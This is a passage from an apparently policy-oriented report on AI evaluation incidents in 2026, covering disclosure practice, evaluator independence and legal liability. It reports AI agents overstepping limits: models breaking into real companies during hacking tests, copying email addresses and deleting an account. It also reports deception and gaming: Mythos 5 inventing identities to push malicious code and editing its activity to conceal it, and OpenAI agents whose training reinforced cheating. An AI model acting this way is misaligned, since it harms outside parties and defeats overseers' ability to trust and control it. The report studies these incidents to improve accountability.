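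- **Government:** They should first meet any legal duty to report. They should then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA, explaining what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it broke into.
- **The public:** They should share information publicly where appropriate. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should do so "as early as feasible".

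The lawyers' summary includes no fixed deadline for any of the voluntary notices. Google could argue that its seven weeks met the "as early as feasible" standard because it needed the time to investigate.

An organisation that ignores the guidance faces no penalty, but the lawyers expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. They also expect the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If so, an evaluator that fails to notify a victim will find that failure harder to defend, even though no statute required notification.

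A Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that the guidance neglects victims. By his count, developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, but the guidance is written mainly for organisations that do such work. He wants companies to keep their own logs out of an agent's reach, retain them for longer and make sure AI developers can find the right person to contact.

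His advice is useful, but his company sells security services, and the estimate that the true number of cases exceeds 80 is his own. The criticism is also only partly fair, because the agencies do tell organisations to notify victims and to set up channels for affected outsiders to report problems. But these practices are voluntary, so victims cannot insist on them. NIST plans further guidance, possibly including a section in its main incident-response manual about AI that causes harm through misuse or malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

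### The argument over Irregular's August post

No law required any of the companies to tell the public about these break-ins. Even the reports that SB 53 does require are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries. The public therefore knows about the Irregular case only from journalists and from what the companies chose to say.

On 7 August, Martin reported that Irregular would not say whether the developers known at that point were the only ones affected. A spokesperson said its investigation was continuing and it could not "go into further details". If Constantin's account is right, Irregular had already told Google about Gemini's break-ins. Confidentiality might explain why it would not name Google or even say how many developers were affected, since "four" would have hinted strongly at Google.

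Irregular published its own post a week later. It wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" out of respect for their own processes, but later in the post it said it had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. The second version fits the facts better, because Google did not confirm its part until 18 September, five weeks after the post.

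The post seems to describe one of Google's incidents without naming the company. It mentions a model that ended up on a site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials there. This matches Google's later account of Gemini, but readers in August could not have known that it pointed to a fourth developer.

Irregular left out dates, the number of affected runs and the number of victims. It described the totals with phrases such as "a handful" and called all the disclosures the "same underlying issue", not materially separate incidents. There is a reasonable case for letting clients speak first, since they know their models best and Irregular may have promised confidentiality, but that explains withholding only clients' names and model details, not dates and totals.

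Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He is right, and software security already makes this distinction. One flaw in a widely used program can lead to thousands of break-ins, which are still considered separate incidents.

The number depends on what is being counted.

| What is counted | Total from public accounts |
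|---|---|
| Underlying faults | 1, according to Irregular |
| Developers whose models broke in | 4 |
| Runs in which Claude broke in | 7 |
| Break-ins, counting each developer and victim once | 9 |
| Different victims | 6 to 9 |

Anthropic's models carried out four of the nine break-ins, Google's three, and OpenAI's and Meta's one each. The number of victims falls to six if models from OpenAI, Meta and Google each hit the company with the shared name and the other victims were all different. Only Irregular and its clients can compare the names. These figures also leave out most of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident database with an AI-generated summary, groups break-ins at three organisations, so counting entries would give yet another total.

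Woodward also saw a contradiction between Irregular's reference to a "single evaluation scenario" and its later remark that internet access was related to many incidents at multiple organisations. But the later remark may have referred to UK AISI's incident and others outside Irregular. He also said that the post gives three incompatible explanations for the shared company name: a human oversight, an obscure domain and the possibility that someone registers a domain after the test is built. The first two are compatible, since a careless check is more likely to miss an obscure website. His practical point still holds, because repeating the check before each run fixes the problem only if the check can find the domain.

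Woodward's criticism of Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of "a customer's systems" was more persuasive. The customers are the AI developers, so a hurried reader could take the sentence to mean that nobody lost any data, even though Opus 4.7 had reached a real company's database. Woodward also complained that the post gave no dates, didn't name the people responsible for the fixes and gave outsiders no way to check its claims.

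The post says twice that affected third parties had received notice, so The Record was wrong to report that it did not say whether they had. But Irregular does not say who notified them, when, or whether the notice reached all of them.

### How UK AISI reported its own incident

UK AISI published its report in early August, within about a week of detecting the problem. It also describes the events as one incident, but gives the figures readers need to count the incidents themselves.

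| | Irregular's August post | UK AISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | "At least thousands" in a typical engagement | 122 |
| Harmful or unsanctioned actions | No total | 19, in 10 runs |
| Models responsible | Not named | Mythos 5 (17 actions) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2) |
| Dates of the activity | Not given | 25 to 28 July |
| Notice to outsiders | Affected parties, with no details | GitHub, its affected users and others |
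| Independent review | Not mentioned | Planned with METR |

AISI explains that the 19 actions fell into a few connected lines of behaviour. Most came from one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

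The agent also tried to get real people or their AI coding tools to run messages and files it sent them through an online transfer service. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. It also admits that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved.

A separate 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. UK AISI followed up on 1 October with an account of its security changes and the work remaining, and on 23 October with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

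The comparison is somewhat unfair to Irregular, because UK AISI's incident lasted three days and involved one evaluation, whereas Irregular had to review months of work for several competing clients. It is also easier to be open about a failed attack than about a model that has taken a company's data. But UK AISI named two developers' models without waiting weeks for the developers to make their own announcements, and OpenAI published its account promptly and thanked the institute for sharing the details. Irregular could have published the number of exposed runs and the dates of the fault without naming anyone.

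### Borrowing from coordinated disclosure

The software industry has long dealt with a similar conflict between secrecy and warning through coordinated disclosure. A person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, who gets time to fix it before the details become public. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this practice could be adapted to flaws in AI models' safeguards. A fault in an evaluator's test environment is a different problem, but some of the same methods would help.

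CISA and four allied agencies published a guide for software suppliers in July 2026. The guide recommends acknowledging a vulnerability report within two or three business days and avoiding blanket confidentiality agreements and silent fixes, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). It also recommends that suppliers give a public identification number to flaws they find themselves, not only to those outsiders report.

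An identification number for the fault would have settled much of the argument about counting. Irregular could have registered the fault once, with the dates it was open and the environments it affected, and each developer could have linked its own break-ins to that number. "One issue" and "nine break-ins" would then both have been correct, and when a fourth developer appeared in September, people would have asked why it was missing from the list.

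The guide also recommends that organisations publish contact details in a standard file called security.txt, so that researchers can find the right person. CISA had seen the need for this when a researcher who found its cloud access keys in a public repository sent nine emails without getting an answer. CISA learned of the leak only when a reporter asked about it. Anthropic may have had difficulty reaching its third victim for a similar reason. A contact file costs almost nothing, but a small company that has never thought about AI testing is unlikely to have one.

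The usual timetable needs more adjustment. Software makers get a period of secrecy because publishing a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers. Google's own Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives them 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they meet that deadline, publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Irregular says that it had resolved its fault before Anthropic's report on 30 July. Thirty days from then would have been 29 August, and Google confirmed its break-ins 20 days after that. The comparison is loose, because the 30 days give users time to install the fix and nobody had to install anything here, but that is, if anything, a reason for a shorter period.

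The evaluator or developer should contact victims as soon as it has identified them, without waiting for a publication date, and keep secret only the details that would help someone else attack them. Ordinary coordinated disclosure aims to prevent a break-in, but here the break-in has already happened, and victims need to change their passwords and save their logs.

Several competing developers would also have to agree on when to publish, and one of them will usually want more time than the rest. A fixed deadline of, say, 14 days from Anthropic's warning would have made the whole case public by 10 August, 39 days before Google's confirmation. But if every developer had been required to wait for that date, Anthropic's report would have come out 11 days later than it did, delaying its warning to other evaluators to check their networks. The deadline should therefore set the latest date for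 publication and allow any developer to publish earlier.

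## Who pays evaluators, who grants them access and what they may publish

An evaluator needs access to the developer's models and often needs the developer's permission to publish its findings, whether from an incident or an ordinary test. This gives developers a good deal of influence over evaluators, even if nobody at the company asks for a favourable result.

### Influence without a request

Some experts are concerned because developers choose their own evaluators, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. A developer that wants an easy review can get one from an honest evaluator whose methods rarely find problems.

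Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that an evaluator may depend on regular contracts from one company. Its staff may still own shares in a developer they once worked for, or may hope to work for one later. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company, and ignored signs of fraud. OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on the result of an assessment. That removes the crudest incentive, but a commercial evaluator still knows that the developer will decide whether to hire it again.

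An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still depend on them. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it says it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A developer that stopped supplying them would raise METR's costs. If it also stopped giving METR access to its unreleased models, METR could no longer test them.

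The developer sets the timetable too, which is why Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

The best evidence that all this affects an evaluator's work is METR's own account of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set themselves up to run without human knowledge or permission. METR writes that needing good relationships with the companies affected the project's design and some decisions made during it. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weak claim is often good editing. Avoiding comparisons is harder to defend, because a legislator or a customer would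 want to know which company was doing worst.

METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information. This could distort the overall picture even if every published finding were correct. Suppose 30 of 100 companies would receive an embarrassing assessment and half of those withdrew. Only 15 of the remaining 85, or about 18%, would then have an embarrassing assessment. There is no evidence that this happened in the pilot, but readers could not have known if another company had joined and left.

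METR's confidentiality rules make such a withdrawal even harder to notice. METR has six levels of confidentiality, and the strictest covers the identity of a developer whose unreleased model it is working on (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know who the developer is, and they use code names. This protects the developer's release plans, but it also prevents outsiders from asking what happened to a review that was never published.

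### What evaluators agree to

OpenAI requires outside testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers all of them compensation, in cash or in free use of its models. Some decline it, but OpenAI does not say which. OpenAI reviewed METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5, and Apollo's on the earlier model o1, before they were published.

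One of OpenAI's contract excerpts lets an evaluator use its work in non-commercial research and publications if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. The excerpt treats an unreleased model's output, and anything the evaluator discovered by using the model, as confidential. This restriction eases when OpenAI releases the model. If OpenAI cancelled a release because of bad test results, the evaluator would need special permission to publish them, although they might be its most important results. Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets.

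Anthropic changed its terms in October 2026. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under Anthropic's new system, as NDTV describes it, evaluators fall into three tiers:

- Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluator can challenge them publicly.
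- The top tier has similar publication rights and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. METR has six people working at this level.

The evaluators who know the least have the weakest publication rights, which is odd because they also have the least to leak. Anthropic may want to know an evaluator better before giving up control over what it publishes. The subject could also be a reason, because SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

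The table compares the terms of six evaluators. "Not found" does not mean that the information is secret.

| Evaluator | Payment from developers | Confidentiality | Who approves publication | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free use of models | Six internal levels | Depends on the project | Funding, access, redactions and vetoes |
| Apollo Research | Not found | OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI, for the o1 report | Not found |
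| Irregular | Commercial firm; fees not found | OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI, for the GPT-5 report | Not found |
| SecureBio | Not found | OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic, for its current review | Not found |
| AVERI | No cash, but free use of models | Confidential report to Google on its Gemini test | Not found | Its funding policy |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Paid by Anthropic | Not found | Not settled in October | Not found |

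METR discloses the most, and its disclosures show how much the terms can differ between projects at the same evaluator.

| METR's work in 2026 | The developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Companies could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the report | Companies removed some details; METR noted this only where it thought the redactions highly relevant |
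| October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it | No redactions; minor edits |
| November assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Work by METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | Anthropic has no veto but can make narrow redactions | METR can object to redactions publicly |

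Anthropic could have blocked the October review completely, but it was published without redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that the company's feedback did not change any of their conclusions. This is only partly reassuring, because they based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report and so had little independent evidence to disclose. A veto can also influence what reviewers write in the first place, and a list of redactions would not show that.

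### A report that readers could not fully check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest case of restrictions limiting what readers could conclude. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and how much of the change was due to AI helping with the research. It had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees.

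METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The published evidence includes benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the best internal model also estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

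But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Readers can examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR on much of what is driving it.

This matters more because another expert who saw the hidden evidence might have reached a different conclusion. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed on some points.

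METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second report from the same day, shows why this is a practical problem. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR describes every redaction important to this review, but an outsider can't settle the question from those descriptions alone.

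Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He may be right, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, and outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction reduced a danger or protected the company's business.

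METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, the report would have appeared to have far more support than readers could verify.

### What an evaluator could tell the public

A routine test needs much the same disclosures, and most of them take little effort. An evaluator can state who paid for the work, what free access it received and whether its staff own shares in the developer. It can also report how many runs it did, how long it had, which safeguards were on and which planned tests it did not finish.

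A list of the evidence an evaluator received is particularly useful because it lets readers tell whether the evaluator saw raw evidence or only the developer's summary of it. In a 2025 review, METR listed the non-public material Anthropic had shared, including an unredacted risk report, a draft internal review of that report and sample data from earlier tests.

Evaluators could also show how a review changed before publication. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it updated its review to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make. It published both versions, with an appendix explaining the differences (METR, 2026). This is much better than stating that the developer requested only minor edits, because readers can judge for themselves whether the edits were minor.

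The hardest findings for an evaluator to disclose are those the developer left out of its system card. Irregular disclosed one for Astra when it mentioned the disabled browser sandbox, which OpenAI's summary left out. If an evaluator needs the developer's approval for every publication, the developer can leave a finding out of its own account and then refuse to let the evaluator publish it.

An evaluator needs at least the right to say that the developer removed something and whether the removal affected the conclusions. This would take one sentence and would not reveal any secrets. In October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and open discussion of limits on access.

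### What evaluators have good reason to withhold

Some results would help an attacker. A collection of successful jailbreaks or detailed biology questions, for example, could be as useful as the details of an unfixed software flaw. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because a developer may train a model on them, even by accident, and the model's score will then overstate its general ability.

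According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency. It says evaluators should clearly state a test's purpose and methods so that others can trust the result and compare it with other tests. They should withhold only sensitive details, such as datasets on hacking or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and what they have learned about jailbreaks.

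For a hacking test like Irregular's, the evaluator could publish the number and difficulty of the challenges, the success rates, the model settings and any protections it had disabled. It would withhold the challenges and the working attacks. It could release details of software flaws on the usual timetable for coordinated disclosure.

The Canadian exceptions don't clearly cover the evidence Anthropic removed in November, which was about why AI research is speeding up and was neither a weapon design nor a test question. McCandlish's argument would add an exception for anything that might help competitors move faster, and a developer could apply that to almost any informative fact about its research. If evaluators accept this exception, someone without a commercial interest should check how developers use it. METR's right to object publicly is a start, but it can't reveal the withheld information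 when it objects, so readers will learn little more than that the two sides disagree.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a trusted evaluator is not a good enough substitute for public evidence, because the science of losing control of AI is young and has no settled methods for measuring the risk. The public can reasonably accept an expert's "pass" in a mature field with agreed tests, but experts in this field are still arguing about what to measure. She thinks it will be impossible to develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Her argument is persuasive for publishing the reasoning behind a risk assessment, but much less so for publishing the details of a working attack, which other researchers rarely need to judge whether a test was sound.

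### The same organisations in several roles

METR has several overlapping roles in its work on Anthropic. Between August and November 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's risk report and studied the pace of the company's research. It also began investigating Anthropic's hacking incidents and placed a team inside the company. Each project makes the others easier because METR already knows the people and systems, but it also gives METR more to lose if the relationship breaks down.

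METR also helps shape the rules. It says it prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to its models' measured abilities, which many developers have since adopted in their safety policies. It now reviews risk reports by one of those developers. It also advises the European AI Office under a paid contract, and its president has given the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident. In July, according to the technology news site The Decoder, METR called for companies to log incidents and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. METR does not charge for such investigations, so it has little financial interest in the proposal, though it would gain access and influence.

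Apollo also advocates assessments that it intends to carry out itself. MINT Research reports that Apollo wants outsiders to examine how a model develops during training, since signs of scheming might disappear before the final version. The technical argument could be correct, but a potential supplier should not be the only one to judge whether developers need the service.

METR and UK AISI have discussed a METR review of the institute's July incident, which could create a conflict of interest. METR lists the institute among its funders, and the review would cover the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which METR had evaluated before release. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove, but it would be better to find another reviewer if one with the necessary skills is available.

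METR's own tests could fail in a similar way. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a more detailed update.

Some overlap in roles is unavoidable while so few people can do the work. One mistaken assumption about which risks matter could therefore affect the tests, the incident investigations and the standards together, and could last a long time because so few others are allowed to see the evidence. Formal independence rules could separate some of these roles, but only if there are enough qualified organisations to fill them.

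### What became of METR's review of Anthropic's incidents

METR investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. According to MINT Research, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board through which the agents had communicated. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour had arisen during training or how to address it. OpenAI published its own analysis of how the behaviour had arisen on the same day as METR's report, and found that a training run had reinforced complex cheating. The public therefore has no independent account of why the agents learned to behave as they did.

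Anthropic offered broader terms. On 31 August it said it planned an independent review by METR, and on 9 September it announced that it had engaged METR for eight weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR's access included transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that Anthropic employees could share confidential information with METR. The two sides can extend the agreement by mutual consent.

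The eight weeks ended on 4 November if they began with the announcement. METR published two reports about Anthropic the next day, but they were about automated research, and The Indian Express notes that this work was separate from the incident investigation.

METR appears not to have published a report on Anthropic's incidents by late November. Its *Updates* page did not list one on 23 November, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits METR's Hugging Face investigation and its main November assessment of Anthropic. METR may have extended the work or still been preparing its report. Until it publishes, nearly everything known about why Claude attacked outsiders comes from Anthropic.

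### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees may matter little to it, but they could matter a great deal to Faculty, which is doing the work. Accenture also helps companies adopt AI, which gives it a commercial reason to avoid alarming them.

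Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The largest developers would each contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so an evaluator would have no reason to please a developer in the hope of another contract. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

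Giving up control over how others spend the money is probably a larger obstacle for a developer than providing it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or at least four times the top of the range Koivula and Tlaie suggest for one company's contribution.

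MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a simpler rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The developer would cover the cost and an outside body would assign the evaluator. This addresses the incentive directly, provided the developer cannot reject evaluators until it gets the one it wants. The developer would still need some right of refusal, since it may have legitimate concerns about an evaluator's security. The assigning body could require a reason for each refusal and publish how many there are.

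Neither arrangement would achieve much if only one firm can run a particular hacking test at short notice, since the developer would get the same evaluator as before. The developer would also decide how long the evaluator has, what it sees and what it may publish, unless the fund required its own terms on these points. Assignment by an outside body seems easier to start, because it doesn't require competitors to agree on a shared budget.

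### Testing without revealing either side's secrets

Some restrictions on access exist because evaluators want to keep their test questions private and developers want to keep their models' weights private. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's usual API has to send its questions in a form the developer can read. The developer could avoid this by giving the evaluator the model's weights, but almost no developer will do that.

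In August 2026, Andrew Trask of OpenMined, which makes software for computing on private data, and 29 co-authors published *Double Blind Evals*. The paper gives the technical details of AVERI's test of Google's Gemini in a sealed area of Google's machines. MINT Research explains that such areas normally protect one customer from the cloud provider, but this one had to protect two parties from each other.

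Google's code for running the model and an evaluator's code for grading it may both contain trade secrets, so the two sides may be unable to read all of each other's code before the test to check that it won't leak anything. The solution was to break the code into very small pieces. Each side can hide some of its code, but the hidden parts may use only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data over the network. AVERI could then approve Google's code without reading all of it. The two sides also had to agree in advance on who would receive the results.

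The test did not fully achieve this design. Google's model needed some proprietary software that was too difficult to replace, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect or restrict all the code. Google's own services also helped verify that the sealed area was genuine, which left AVERI partly dependent on the company it was testing. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small enough to fit on a single graphics processor. The paper puts the extra computing cost below 5% and identifies the legal agreements and code review as the main expense.

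Still, if the method's protections work, an evaluator can reuse a private set of questions without worrying that the developer will train on them. Governments could also test models with classified material they would never send to a company.

The technology AVERI used to test Google's Gemini does not affect who may publish the results. AVERI took no payment for the test and gave Google a confidential report, but no score for Gemini became public. Readers learned that the method could work, but not how safe the model was. An evaluator using this technology would still need a contract that lets it publish the score.

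## Who is liable for damage to outsiders

A company that a model breaks into during a test has no contract with the developer or the evaluator, so it must rely on general law to recover its losses. No court is yet known to have decided a case about this kind of accident, and Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026). The rules also vary by country and by US state. Most of the companies breached in Irregular's tests remain unnamed.

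### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the breached company would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, did not take reasonable care and caused a kind of damage that the law compensates.

Carelessness would probably be easiest to prove against Irregular, which ran the machines. A developer is harder to sue successfully, because a company is not normally liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this rule in 2020 in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants*. US courts make exceptions, including one for inherently dangerous work. Running a model skilled at hacking with its safeguards off might qualify, but that argument is untested.

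The breached company would therefore do better to sue the developer for the developer's own negligence. Anthropic, for example, did not ask for proof that the network was closed. The claimant could cite the precautions Anthropic later said could have helped, though reasonable care may not have required all of them. In US federal courts, the claimant generally could not use Anthropic's later improvements to prove negligence.

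Whether Irregular or the developer should have checked the isolation may matter less to the victim than to the two companies. If both were careless and together caused a single loss, English law lets the victim recover all of it from either one, and the companies can then divide the cost between them. California does the same for economic losses. Some other US states make each defendant liable only for its own share, so a victim there might not recover the share owed by an insolvent evaluator.

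The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. English and American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Most of the cost of a break-in is financial, such as paying investigators, changing passwords and informing customers. Courts have not settled how far data counts as property. Opus 4.7's deletion of a user's account looks more like property damage than its copying of email addresses does.

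Defendants would also argue that the victim's weak security contributed to the damage. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model used SQL injection, a well-known way of slipping commands into a database, and credentials exposed on a debugging page, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Courts usually reduce damages for this kind of carelessness rather than deny them entirely.

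### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), creates crimes and also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Intent is difficult to prove here because no employee told a model to attack a real company. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

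Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate that the reports on the Hugging Face breach would read like a confession if they described employees instead of AI agents. But he also testified that existing hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for these hacks.

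A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), is more optimistic about claimants' chances. It cites a provision covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly" causes damage. Switching off a model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the internet might count as reckless. However, recklessness here applies to the damage, so the claimant would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

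The two precedents that Mondaq cites are limited because both defendants meant their software to enter other people's machines, even if they did not want the damage, whereas in Irregular's tests people meant the models to attack simulated machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system.

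Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident can claim it did not know its models could do this. This argument is strong for future tests but weaker for the Irregular break-ins, which seem to have happened before anyone noticed the first of them.

The CFAA also does not allow civil claims for negligently designed software, so a victim could not use it to sue over a badly built test environment. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but the order did not change what counts as illegal access.

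California law looks more promising. The state's hacking statute covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. The system's owner can sue for losses, including the cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. Another California law, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which covers evaluators as well as developers. But a claimant under the hacking statute would still have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly, and the defendant could argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

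The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) relies on both laws in its lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If the court rules on "knowingly", the ruling would also matter to the companies breached in Irregular's tests.

### Computer-misuse law in the United Kingdom

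The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar problem. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to access a program or data and to know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but they must still know that their act is unauthorised. An employee who started one of Irregular's tests presumably believed that all the targets were simulated.

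The Act creates crimes but no right to compensation. The breached company could report the break-in to the police, but to recover its losses it would probably have to sue for negligence or breach of confidence. British prosecutors would need a sufficient link to the UK, such as a victim whose computers were there.

### Data-protection law

A breached company could lose more under data-protection law than it recovers. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation from an organisation that breaks the rules on protecting their data, and regulators can fine it. Customers whose email addresses a model copied would probably claim first against the company that held the addresses. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a break-in does not by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate, but the company has to prove that its security was appropriate. That would be difficult if the model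 got in with a guessed password or an exposed credential.

The company could try to pass these costs on to the developer or evaluator, but it would have to show that GDPR applied to them. GDPR places its main duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data. That description fits badly when a model took the data by accident, but better if the developer or evaluator then chooses to keep the transcripts that contain it. The company wants the stolen data deleted but may need the transcripts as evidence.

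The UK also has an offence of knowingly or recklessly obtaining personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. This may fit a carelessly run test better than the Computer Misuse Act, because recklessness can be enough. However, the penalty is a fine, and none of it goes to the victim.

### Lawsuits and investigations

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or police inquiry over the Irregular break-ins appears to be public. In August, Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether victims were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had contacted them. None of the four answered. There may have been private settlements or inquiries, or the losses may have been too small to justify suing.

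The known cases target OpenAI and concern other events. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST claims it was harmed because its staff had to spend time educating people about the breach, and Hugging Face is not involved in the lawsuit. A judge could therefore dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI broke the hacking law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A company would have a much more direct claim if a model had entered its own systems.

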